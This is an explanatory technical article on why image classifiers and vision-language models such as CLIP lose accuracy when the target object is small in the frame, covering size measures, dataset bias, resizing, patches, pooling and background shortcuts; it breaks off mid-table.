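# Reliability of image classifiers when the target object is small in the frame

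## Image classifiers and what counts as a small object

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "street" or "tumour present", to a whole picture. Classifiers become less reliable when the object that should decide the label takes up only a small part of the picture. Suppose a camera on a delivery van takes a picture of a road, 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, that shows parked cars, shopfronts and, in the distance, a woman stepping off the kerb. The classifier returns "street", which is correct but useless for a system meant to report people in the road.

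In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, on photographs of cows. It labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels described the scene but omitted the animal: "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or higher. Beery and colleagues attribute the omission to the unusual setting, not the cow's size, but classifiers tend to omit small objects in the same way.

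### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. Convolutional neural networks, long the standard design for classifiers, take input of a fixed size, so software first resizes every picture to the same width and height. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give 224 × 224 pixels as typical. At that size, the model receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, regardless of the photograph's original resolution.

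From these numbers the model computes one raw score, z, for every label on its list. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If "street" scores 5, "pedestrian" 2 and "bicycle" 1, softmax turns these scores into shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the program prints "street", the label with the highest share. Because the shares must add up to one, strong evidence for a street lowers the share for a pedestrian, even though the picture contains both. Clarifai's five scores near 1 therefore cannot have come from a single softmax. A service of that kind scores each label separately, so it could in principle have returned "beach" and "cow" together.

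An image classifier's task depends on its list of labels. ImageNet is the photograph collection behind the best-known competition in the field. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a classification task with 1,000 categories and exactly one correct label for each picture, however many things the picture shows. Google's Open Images collection has 19,794 classes for whole images, including scenes such as "sunset" and events such as "birthday" (*The Open Images Dataset V4*, 2018). A classifier may also have only two labels. *Visual Wake Words Dataset* (Chowdhery, Warden and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for tiny models on cheap chips. These models only have to tell "person" from "not-person" and wake a larger system when somebody appears.

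Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, let the user write the list of possible labels. One such model, CLIP, scores how well a caption fits an image, so the candidate captions serve as labels. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using a photograph of a pot and a chair. When both objects are in the middle, CLIP gives a high probability to "a pot and a chair". When the pot is off to one side but still in plain view, CLIP gives a higher probability to "a chair" than to "a pot and a chair".

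Unlike a classifier, a detector outputs a list of boxes around objects, with coordinates, a label and a score for each. For the street photograph, it might output nine boxes labelled "car" and one labelled "pedestrian". It doesn't have to choose between a label for the woman and one for the street, but it can still miss her.

Boxes are expensive because people must draw them on the training pictures, and Open Images has them for only 600 of its classes. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Russakovsky and colleagues point out that this rule is harsh on small objects. A 20 × 20 pixel box that completely encloses a 10 × 10 pixel object is off by about five pixels in each dimension, roughly the error of a careful human annotator, but it fails because the overlap is only 100/400, or 0.25. The ImageNet organisers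 therefore relaxed the rule for objects below about 25 × 25 pixels.

### Two measures of small

The object-to-image ratio is the object's area divided by the area of the whole image. Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) use it in *Needles in Haystacks* to compare image datasets. They report that objects in ImageNet fill at least 1% of the frame, while cancer cells on a microscope slide can occupy as little as a millionth of one percent, which would be ten pixels in a billion-pixel image.

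Pixels on target, the other measure, is the width or height of the object in pixels. It makes no reference to the rest of the picture. The two measures can give opposite verdicts, as they do for the woman at the kerb and a second woman in a tiny frame from an old security camera:

| | Street photograph | Security frame |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 4,000 × 3,000 pixels | 160 × 120 pixels |
| Woman's box | 150 × 400 pixels | 18 × 48 pixels |
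| Object-to-image ratio | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Under 1% of the image? | yes | no |
| Area under 32 × 32 pixels? | no | yes |

The woman in the street photograph takes up little of the image, but the camera recorded enough detail that anyone who enlarged that part could probably describe her coat. The woman in the security frame takes up nine times as large a share of her image, yet enlarging it would not reveal her face. The pixel count also depends on whether it is measured before or after the image is resized. Resizing the street photograph to 224 × 224 leaves the ratio at 0.5% but makes the woman only about eight pixels wide.

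The last two rows of the table give the common cut-offs. *Small Object Detection* (Nikouei, Baroutian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports both: under 1% of the image area, or under 32 × 32 pixels, the limit used in COCO, a popular dataset of everyday scenes with boxes marking the objects. Neither is a universal standard. *Boundary and Position Information Mining for Aerial Small Object Detection* (2026) gives a relative range of 0.08% to 0.58%. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024), a larger successor to Visual Wake Words, classes a person as "far" below 10% of the picture. *COST* (2025) considers a pixel limit alone unreasonable for video because resolution varies widely between clips, so it requires an object to be under both 1% of the frame and about 22 × 22 pixels.

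A single cut-off is also too coarse when nearly every object is tiny. *AVID* (2026), a collection of distant birds and drones, has 35,952 boxed objects, and 99.0% of them are small by COCO's rule, so the rule does little to separate easy objects from hard ones. About two thirds of the objects have sides equivalent to 8 to 16 pixels in the camera image. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) handles a similar concentration of small objects by adding boundaries at 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 pixels.

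In published figures, "percent of the image" can mean a share of the image's width or of its area. Nikouei and colleagues describe road signs under 30 × 30 pixels in a 2,048 × 2,048 photograph as less than 1.5% of the image, which is their share of the width. By area, such a sign fills about 0.02%. Most of these ratios are also based on bounding boxes, which include some background and so overstate the size of thin or slanting objects.

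### Conspicuous and decisive

The word "salient" causes a similar confusion. In vision research it means conspicuous: Schauerte and Stiefelhagen (2015), in *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images*, describe saliency as the quality that makes some things stand out from their neighbours and immediately grab attention. But people also call an object salient when the correct label depends on it. In a portrait of a dog, the dog is salient in both senses. In the street photograph, a bright red van in the foreground may attract the most attention, but whether "pedestrian" is correct depends on the woman behind it.

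The decisive object, or target, is the object that should determine the label, whether or not it is easy to notice. Everything else in the picture is context. The target depends on the question. If the same photograph goes to a system that checks whether a loading bay is free, the target becomes the red van, and the woman is part of the context.

In safety work, many decisive targets are easy to overlook. Nikouei and colleagues mention unattended bags in surveillance footage and microcalcifications, the specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. Beery and colleagues describe animals in wildlife camera images that are far away, half hidden by bushes, or the same colour as the ground. They note that biologists who cannot make out an animal in one frame often flip through the neighbouring frames until something moves. A classifier that works on single images cannot do this.

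Datasets built for research on conspicuous objects are a poor guide to images in which the target is small. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen analysed one whose makers started with more than 60,000 pictures from the web and kept only those with a distinct object that viewers could agree on. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen caution that every picture in it has something that stands out.

### Why training photographs show large, central objects

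People taking photographs usually move closer to their subject and put it near the middle of the frame, a habit known as photographer's bias. *Centered Masking for Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) traces this habit to rules of composition that place the subject either in the centre or a third of the way in, away from the edges. Cropping the photograph afterwards has the same effect.

In the 1,000 web pictures that Schauerte and Stiefelhagen examined, the main objects tended to be near the centre. Their positions had a standard deviation of about 15% of the picture's width, compared with 29% if they were scattered evenly over the frame. Their average position was within a quarter of one percent of the exact centre, but that alone would prove little, since an even scatter would also average out to the centre.

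Objects in ImageNet also tend to be large in the frame. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object fills 35.8% of the picture in the average category. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, also used ImageNet's bounding boxes but put the average at about half. Even the lower estimate is about seventy times the share of the frame filled by the woman at the kerb. Azulay and Weiss examined one category, the Tibetan terrier, and found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the dog's face.

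The way researchers gather pictures probably adds to this. ImageNet's makers typed the name of each category into search engines, and a search for "whippet" brings up pictures in which a whippet is the main subject. To find cluttered scenes for its detection task, the same team had to search for phrases such as "African safari" and "kitchenette", and it threw out test pictures in which the target filled more than half the frame.

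Some datasets deliberately exclude small targets from a label. Chowdhery and colleagues label a picture "person" only if a person's bounding box covers more than 0.5% of it. If the only person's box covers exactly 0.5%, the picture does not get the label, and a model that answers "person" would be marked wrong. Banbury and colleagues set their default threshold at 5%. They tried 0.5% and found that it hurt their models' performance in other conditions by more than they thought worthwhile. A 5% threshold is reasonable for a doorbell camera, but less so for a camera watching a railway line.

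*Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) reports that the bias towards centred objects affects accuracy, especially for objects near the border, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and so should, in theory, recognise a dog anywhere in the image. Azulay and Weiss found that networks gave steady answers for pictures that resembled their training photographs. For unusual pictures, such as a distant dog among other objects, shifting the image by a single pixel changed the top label up to about 30% of the time.

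Many cameras operate without a photographer. A motion sensor triggers a wildlife camera, so the animal may be off-centre, out of focus, or much too near or too far, according to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021). At some sites, up to 70% of the pictures contain no animal, because wind in the trees triggered the camera. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen make the same point about surveillance cameras and robots.

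### Counting right answers, misses and false alarms

Ten street pictures are enough to define the basic measures. Suppose a classifier has two labels, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and gives these answers:

| Picture | Pedestrian's share of the image | Model's top label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | pedestrian | correct |
| 2 | 6% | pedestrian | correct |
| 3 | 0.5% | no pedestrian | miss |
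| 4 | 0.3% | no pedestrian | miss |
| 5 | none present | no pedestrian | correct |
| 6 | none present | no pedestrian | correct |
| 7 | none present | no pedestrian | correct |
| 8 | none present | no pedestrian | correct |
| 9 | none present | no pedestrian | correct |
| 10 | none present | pedestrian | false alarm |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring label is the one marked correct. Here that is seven out of ten, or 70%. Recall is the share of images containing the target in which the system reports it, here two out of four, or 50%. The other two, which show the distant pedestrians, are misses. A false alarm is a report of the target in an image that does not contain it. There is one among the six images without a pedestrian, perhaps because of a postbox. The 70% accuracy figure does not show that both misses are distant pedestrians.

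Recall is usually defined slightly differently for detectors. Russakovsky and colleagues count objects, so if one photograph shows five pedestrians and the detector draws boxes around four, recall is 80%. If recall is counted by image, that photograph is a success because the detector reported a pedestrian. Counting by image is enough for an alarm that only has to go off when somebody is there, but a car that must steer around each pedestrian needs the count by object.

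## How resizing, patches and pooling weaken a small object

A camera at a railway crossing records frames of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. In one frame, a dog on the track fits within an area of 60 × 60 pixels, or 0.17% of the frame, and the classifier should answer "animal on track". A person looking at the full-size picture would probably recognise the dog, but the classifier works from a much smaller copy.

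### Resizing and the centre crop

Standard software for a 224 × 224 classifier shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts a 224 × 224 square out of the middle. The railway frame shrinks by a factor of about 4.2, to 455 × 256 pixels. The dog is then about 14 pixels wide and covers about 200 pixels instead of 3,600.

The crop keeps 224 of the 455 columns, so it discards about half of the frame's width, plus an eighth of its height. If the dog is near the middle, the crop helps a little by removing scenery, which raises the dog's share of the image from 0.17% to 0.40%. If the dog is in the left or right quarter of the frame, the crop removes it, and no improvement to the model can help. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) links the centre crop to photographer's bias, the tendency to put the subject near the middle, which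 does not apply to a camera bolted to a post.

Other methods keep the whole frame. The software can squash the picture into a square, distorting its shape. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes scaling the longer side to fit and filling the rest of the square with black. Both save the edges of the frame but make the dog narrower:

| Method | Dog in the model's input | Share of the input | Frame area cut off |
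|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter side to 256, then centre crop | 14 × 14 pixels | 0.40% | 57% |
| Squash to 224 × 224 | 7 × 12 pixels | 0.17% | none |
| Longer side to 224, then black padding | 7 × 7 pixels | 0.10% | none |

Shrinking can also add errors. If software keeps every fourth pixel instead of averaging groups of pixels, fine patterns such as gravel turn into coarse patterns that were never there, an effect called aliasing. The false pattern depends on exactly where the pixels fall. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work linking aliasing to networks' sensitivity to small shifts of the image, the weakness that Azulay and Weiss measured.

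Image quality therefore matters mainly at the size the model receives. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Three of the models take inputs only 224 or 336 pixels across. Adding blur and noise to the full-size pictures barely changed how often these three relied on the picture rather than on expectation, because shrinking removed most of the damage. Adding blur and noise after resizing had a clear effect. Similarly, a sharper camera at the crossing would add little if the software then discarded the extra detail.

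### Grids coarser than the object

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the picture and records how strongly each one responds at each position. It then repeats the process on the resulting map. It also halves the map's width and height several times, which is called downsampling. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reduces a 224 × 224 input to a 7 × 7 map with 2,048 numbers at each position. Neighbouring positions are 32 input pixels apart, so the dog covers about a fifth of one cell.

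The network can still keep information about the dog, because its early layers work on a finer grid. If their filters respond to fur or legs, later layers can carry that response forward as one of the 2,048 numbers. But later layers cannot recover the dog from the coarse map if the early filters did not respond to it.

A position's receptive field is the area of the input that can affect it. A single 3 × 3 filter has a receptive field three pixels wide, and a second filter on top widens it to five. After the resolution is halved once, each further filter adds four pixels instead of two. A receptive field narrower than the target cannot cover all of it, while a much wider one mixes the target with its surroundings. In the last layers of a deep network, the fields are wide and overlap heavily, so several positions respond to the dog, and all of them also respond to the rails and gravel.

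Vision transformers, now the main alternative to convolutional networks, first cut the input into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels. A single linear projection turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, so a 224 × 224 input gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Layers of self-attention then combine information across the tokens. The dog, at 14 pixels, is narrower than one patch, but if its position is random, the chance that it falls within a single patch is only about one in 80. About four times in five, the grid splits it among four patches.

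Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, trained the same model design with smaller and smaller patches, down to single pixels. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64, accuracy rose from 69.2% with 16-pixel patches to 80.9% with one-pixel patches. At 224 × 224, it rose only from 82.6% to 84.6%. Coarse patches did more harm when the objects had fewer pixels. The experiment did not change the objects' share of the picture, so it did not measure dilution by the background.

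Smaller patches require more computation. One-pixel patches turn a 224 × 224 picture into 50,176 tokens, 256 times as many as 16-pixel patches do, and the computation for ordinary self-attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues had to use a different design for their longest sequences. Larger patches remain common. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) lists a patch size of 16 pixels for the versions of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 that it compares.

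*Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) shows examples of medical images that models with 2-pixel patches classify correctly and models with 28-pixel patches do not. Its images are far smaller than clinical scans, so the result may not carry over to a full-size radiograph. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of models that can give one image several labels, calls small objects a major bottleneck but reports that patch-based models handle them better than convolutional ones.

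### Objects look larger in training than in use

A network that has learned to recognise a dog 100 pixels wide may not recognise the same dog at 14 pixels. Touvron and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have no built-in way to handle changes of scale and must learn to do so from examples. They also found that standard training makes objects look larger than they do at test time.

During training, the usual software cuts a random rectangle out of each picture and enlarges or shrinks it to 224 × 224. The rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the picture, 54% on average according to *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020). At test time the software uses the larger centre crop described above. For a square picture, with σ as the square root of the share that the training crop covers, an object's width at test time relative to its width in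 training is

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}$$

Touvron and colleagues put this ratio's average at about 0.80. At the extreme, when the training crop covers only 8% of the picture, the object looks about a third as wide at test time as it did in training. This shrinkage adds to the effect of photographer's bias.

Random cropping can also cut a small target out of a training image without changing the label. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, a crop covering 54% of the area misses it 46% of the time, and the network is then trained on, for example, an empty track labelled "animal on track".

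Touvron and colleagues' remedy was to enlarge the test images. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 × 224 scored 77.0% on ImageNet at that size and 78.4% at 288 × 288, but only 76.6% at 448 × 448. Larger inputs produce a larger final feature map, which changes the range of values that reach the last layer. With a few of its last layers retrained to adjust for this, the network reached 79.0% at 384 × 384. Shrinking the test images reduced accuracy much more, to 65.4% at 128 × 128 and 29.4% at 64 × 64.

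Later models don't require a fixed input size. *Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) presented NaViT, a vision transformer that packs patches from several pictures into one sequence, so the pictures can differ in size and shape. For the same amount of computation, training on a mix of sizes worked as well as or better than training on one size, even when the model was tested at that size. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gradual shift towards encoders that take pictures at their original resolution, and identifies cutting large pictures into tiles as the main alternative.

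Models that accept pictures of different shapes can still shrink them a great deal. One version of SigLIP 2, a vision-language model, roughly keeps the picture's shape but scales it to fit within a set number of patches (*SigLIP 2* (2025)). With a limit of 256 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, the railway frame would shrink to about 336 × 192 pixels. The edges of the frame would be kept, but the dog would be 10 or 11 pixels wide.

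*Clipstral* (2026) presents a model from Mistral that matches images and videos with text. In training, its random crops cover at least half of each image, which narrows the gap between training and use. The training software then limits the longer side to 224 pixels for 90% of images and to 1,036 pixels for the rest. The model keeps its accuracy at input sizes from 224 to 1,036 pixels.

### How averaging dilutes the evidence

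After its last layer, a network has a list of numbers for each position in the picture. Pooling merges these lists into one for the whole picture. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes averaging over all positions as standard in convolutional networks. Vision transformers usually add an extra token, called the CLS token, that gathers information from the patches through attention.

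The effect of averaging is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose the right label, "animal on track", has one rival, "empty track". Each position on the dog favours the right label by m points of raw score, and every other position favours the rival by b. The dog fills a share p of the positions. Because the final scoring step only multiplies and adds, scoring the average gives the same result as averaging the scores. The right label's lead is therefore

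$$D = pm - (1-p)b$$

and the right label wins only when

$$p > \frac{b}{m+b}$$

If m = 10 and b = 0.5, a position on the dog carries 20 times as much evidence as a position on the track, and the threshold is 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%. A square covering 4.8% of a 224 × 224 input is about 49 pixels wide, which is about 206 pixels in the original frame.

The dog covers 0.4% of the positions. These add 0.04 to the lead of "animal on track" over "empty track", and the rest subtract 0.498, which leaves −0.46. Softmax turns this into 39% for "animal on track" and 61% for "empty track". To make "animal on track" the more likely class, each position on the dog would have to add about 250 times as much as each position on the track subtracts.

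Real networks differ from this calculation in several ways. The context may not favour a rival label, and may even support the right one, as a football pitch does for a ball. There is then no threshold, although tests with altered backgrounds often find that context does favour a rival. Real classifiers also have many rival labels, and the right label must score higher than all of them. Training can also change m and b, for example if the network learns to ignore gravel.

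The calculation also keeps m fixed as the target shrinks. Vankadaru and DuTell cut the unexpected object out of each picture, shrank it to half its size and pasted it back over a blurred background. On the four models they tested, the right answer's raw-score lead over the expected answer fell by 0.60 to 1.08 on average, enough to cut its odds against that answer by a factor of roughly two to three. Pasting the object back at its original size made no difference, so the editing did not cause the drop. Enlarging the object did not help.

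The positions also influence one another. In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find another picture of the same object. They rendered 3,021 digital objects at five camera distances against plain grey. When they averaged only the patches outside the object's box, the model still found the right object 58% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62% when they also left out the patches next to the object, so the result did not come from the object's outline. Attention had carried information about the object into patches that showed only grey. The share of positions that hold evidence can therefore be much larger than the object's share of the image area.

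Even neutral context can drown out a small target. Suppose the context favours neither label on average, but its score varies randomly from position to position with standard deviation s. Averaging over N independent positions leaves random variation of s/√N, while one position on the target adds only m/N. The ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{m/N}{s/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{m}{s\sqrt{N}}$$

so a picture with four times as many positions halves it.

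### Maximum and attention pooling

Maximum pooling keeps the highest value of each feature found anywhere in the picture. A strong response at one position is enough to signal a dog, so the dog's share of the area no longer matters directly. But that response can also come from something in the background. If each background object independently has a 0.1% chance of being mistaken for the target, the chance of at least one false match is 2.5% with 25 objects and 33% with 400.

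Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the features at each position. In the example above, the 4.8% threshold then applies to the dog's share of the weight, not its share of the area. To reach it, a position on the dog would need about 12 times the weight of a position on the track. The network has to learn to assign that weight, which requires it to already detect that the position is important.

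No pooling method was best in every test. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) compared pooling methods in transformers and found that averaging was the best of the fixed rules and maximum pooling was consistently worse. Attention pooling often did poorly unless there was plenty of training data. One task was recognising types of places, which suits averaging because it depends on the whole scene. In *WildFin* (2026), a study of fish behaviour, attention pooling beat averaging with nearly every network. The exception was a network whose training may spread information across all its tokens, so concentrating on a few would lose some of it. *Clipstral* uses maximum pooling because it worked best in the project's own tests.

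### Finding one digit among hundreds

Pawlowski and colleagues tested the effect of the object-to-image ratio directly, using one set of artificial pictures and one of real tissue. The artificial pictures contained handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, scattered over a blank canvas. The network had to decide whether a picture contained a 3. Half the pictures had exactly one, and the rest had none.

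The digits always stayed the same size, and only the canvas grew. The target therefore never lost any pixels, unlike the dog at the crossing. To keep the density of digits roughly constant, the researchers added more of them as the canvas grew:

| Canvas | Ratio of the 3 to the image | Other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 19.1% | 2 |
| 128 × 128 | 4.8% | 5 |
| 256 × 256 | 1.2% | 25 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.3% | 100 |
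| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.075% | 400 |

The tissue pictures were crops from microscope slides, and the classifier had to detect whether they contained breast cancer that had spread. Pawlowski and colleagues sorted the crops into four ranges by their share of cancerous tissue, from 50–100% down to 0.1–1%. In both sets, each training picture had only a yes-or-no label, with no marks showing where the target was.

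One study tested 48 networks, combining three receptive field sizes (9, 33 and 177 pixels), four network sizes and four pooling methods. The pooling methods were averaging, maximum, attention and logsumexp, a smoothed version of the maximum. The study repeated each experiment six times with different random starting points.

With about 11,000 training pictures, the best digit networks did reasonably well at ratios above 0.3%. Below that, accuracy was poor or no better than guessing. For tissue, the limit was about 1%. The dog at 0.4% would be doubtful by either standard, although these limits are specific to their datasets.

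With more training data, networks could classify smaller objects. Pawlowski and colleagues varied the digit training set from 1,400 to 22,552 pictures and found that the number needed for a given accuracy rose rapidly as the object-to-image ratio fell. Larger networks also did better on digits, especially at small ratios, but not when trained on only about 3,000 pictures. On tissue images, larger networks gave no clear benefit. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of distinct tumours, since the thousands of crops in each training set came from only 20 to 235 separate lesions.

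The two sets also favoured different designs:

| | Digits | Tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Best receptive field | 33 or 177 pixels, large enough to cover a digit | 9 pixels |
| Best pooling at the smallest ratios | maximum | average or attention |
| Pooling at larger ratios | little difference | little difference |

Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that cancer shows mainly in the texture of the tissue, which a small receptive field can capture, while a network has to see a digit whole. Something similar might explain the pooling results, since texture spreads over many positions while the digit 3 is in one place. But there were so few lesions that the tissue result could also be due to chance.

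At small object-to-image ratios, some of the digit networks scored close to chance even on their own training images, despite considerable tuning. The same networks could memorise the labels of an equal number of images of random noise, so they had enough capacity. Networks with maximum pooling failed least often. One likely reason is that maximum pooling sends each training correction to the position with the strongest response, while averaging spreads it over the whole canvas.

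In tests at a ratio of 1.2%, accuracy also fell as the training set moved away from an even split between the two kinds of picture, even though the researchers repeated the rarer kind to compensate. This matters for a railway camera, whose recordings will contain very few dogs.

In the digit experiment, the canvas and the amount of clutter grew together, so their effects cannot be separated. The experiment does show that a target can become undetectable even when it keeps all its pixels and the context does not favour the wrong answer, since the other digits were equally common in both kinds of picture.

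### What later work has changed

Meivar and colleagues also removed the clutter by pasting the same picture of an object, always 256 pixels along its longer side, onto plain grey canvases from 256 to 1,536 pixels wide. DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, turned each canvas into a list of numbers. The lists for the smallest and largest canvases had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

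The researchers also measured how much of the difficulty comes from lost detail. Each of 12 networks had to match an object seen at one distance with the same object at another. The researchers then cropped both pictures tightly around the object and enlarged them, so the object filled both frames but the distant one stayed blurry. For DINOv3, this raised the rate of correct matches from 78.5% to 96.0%. It removed about 80% or more of the errors in nine of the 12 networks. CLIP and SigLIP 2 depended more on detail, with 40% and 56% of their errors remaining.

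Meivar and colleagues studied how networks match one picture with another. Networks designed for several scales handled blur well, but differences in object-to-image ratio still caused errors. They matched small objects with each other reliably, but not with large ones. A classifier trained on large objects and then tested on small ones faces a similar mismatch, so the finding probably applies to classification too, although the study did not test that.

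Training can reduce the problem. The same researchers gave DINOv3 less than an hour of extra training on 25,000 unlabelled pictures, teaching it to produce similar numbers for a picture and a shrunken copy on a grey background. In a search through 100 million real pictures, the top result was then correct for 60.2% of queries, up from 55.0% before the extra training.

Models can miss small details even when they receive a picture at almost full size. *Clipstral* introduces a test with 191 pictures averaging 2,246 × 1,583 pixels. For each picture, the model must choose between two to four captions that differ only in a small detail, such as whether distant statues are golden or white. The models received the pictures at almost full size, yet they all scored within 10 percentage points of guessing, while people chose correctly 98.6% of the time. Some of the models accept only short texts, which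 may have cut off the words that distinguished the captions, but the Clipstral model has no such limit and also scored within 10 points of guessing.

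## How backgrounds and larger objects decide the label

A classifier can mislabel a picture even when the target is still visible after resizing and the network responds to it, because something else in the picture may give another label more support.

The background can decide the label when the target object is small. Fatima and colleagues show a goldfish pasted over a background associated with sea lions. A strong convolutional network labels the 224-pixel-wide picture "goldfish" when the fish is 112 pixels wide, but "sea lion" when the fish is 84 pixels wide, even though the picture contains no sea lion. The network has learned which scenes usually go with sea lions, and once the fish is small enough, the scene affects the label more than the fish does. Researchers call this kind of cue a background shortcut.

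The support can also come from a second object whose class is on the list. In the street photograph, "van" and "pedestrian" are both correct labels. Training on photographs of fish in unusual places can make a model rely less on the background, but it does not settle the choice between the van and the woman, because a model that recognises both perfectly still has to rank one above the other.

### Smaller objects, stronger backgrounds

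To measure background shortcuts at different sizes, Fatima and colleagues cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures and filled the holes with inpainting software, which paints in a plausible background. They then pasted each object back at three sizes, either on its own background or on a random one. ResNet-50 gave these results for objects in the centre of the picture:

| Object's share of the image | Accuracy, own background | Accuracy, random background | Share of accuracy kept |
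|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 50% |
| 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 23% |

Shrinking the object lowered accuracy by 27 points even on its own background. Changing the background lowered it by another 19 points at the largest object size and 30 at the smallest. A vision transformer first trained as part of CLIP showed the same pattern. Training on more varied pictures raised accuracy for centred objects on their own backgrounds but lowered it for objects in a corner of a random background.

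The experiment pasted whole bounding boxes, so each object appeared in a visible rectangle of its original surroundings. The "own background" column also includes some pictures that the network could have labelled from the scene alone.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, estimated which part of a picture caused each error. Their method groups patches with similar content, blocks the model's attention to one group at a time, and measures how much the picture's match with the predicted label drops. If the most influential groups lie mainly outside the object, the error counts as background-driven. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, and then varied the objects' size, position and angle.

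Of all these changes, shrinking the object increased background-driven errors the most. In one of OpenAI's CLIP models, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, while the background-driven share of errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Background-driven errors rose from about 7% to 25% of all pictures. The background-driven share of errors rose in all 18 models tested and roughly doubled in most, including the largest. Some of the increase may come from the method, since a small object covers few patches and a slightly imprecise map of influence will fall mostly on the background.

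### Objects in unrelated scenes

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) kept object size roughly constant and varied how well the object fitted the scene. They pasted cutouts from 918 ImageNet classes into 260 scenes whose original objects they had removed, which gave 953,862 pictures.

Their measure of fit comes from classifiers themselves. A classifier's last layer stores a list of numbers, u, for each class. The distance between classes i and j is

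$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they then ranked every class by its distance from the object that had originally been there.

Across 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew. It was 9 to 19 percentage points lower at the 25 furthest ranks than at the 25 closest, depending on the model, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

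Object size explains little of the fall. The software chose each object's size and position independently of distance, and the average bounding box filled 20.5% of the picture at the closest ranks and 20.2% at the furthest. Bersch and colleagues estimate that this difference accounts for about 0.4 of the 14.5 points. Adjusting for size and position together barely changed the trend. Some cutouts are harder to recognise than others in any scene, and adjusting for that as well reduced the average fall to 9.9 points. The trend remained negative in all 35 models.

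"Unrelated" has a narrow meaning here, because the distances reflect how classifiers separate classes. When the researchers instead measured distance with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree, accuracy fell at first and then rose as distance increased. The trend is also an average over 260 scenes. In 76 of them, accuracy tended to rise with distance. This happened more often in scenes such as rooms and roads than in natural landscapes. Bersch and colleagues could not establish why.

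They also read off the label that each patch in one vision transformer would give on its own. In some errors, which they call "found-but-lost", many patches gave the right class but the final answer was wrong. The right class was among the top five labels in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes promoted the second-ranked label corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 right answers wrong, although the researchers chose the rule using the same pictures. Most of the fall in accuracy, however, came from pictures in which few patches gave the right class.

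These objects were large compared with those in typical railway camera images. The fall might be steeper for small targets, since a random background harmed the classification of small objects more in Fatima and colleagues' experiment.

### CLIP's bias towards larger objects

Relative size matters when the competing evidence comes from a second object. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, tested this with ComCO, a set of about 190,000 computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains two to five objects from a list of 72, including dogs, cars and forks. The researchers made one object larger than the rest and varied its position, so that size would not be confused with placement.

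CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers. In the retrieval test, the researchers compared the list for a whole scene with the lists for pictures of single objects to find the closest match. In the classification test, they trained a simple classifier to name the large object from the scene's list, and a separate one for each small object. The second test shows whether the list contains information about an object, even if that information has little influence on the match.

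*Analyzing CLIP’s Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025) sets out both results for scenes with one large and three small objects. LAION is a public collection of captioned web pictures:

| Model | Large object named | Each small object named | Large object is closest match | Each small object is closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
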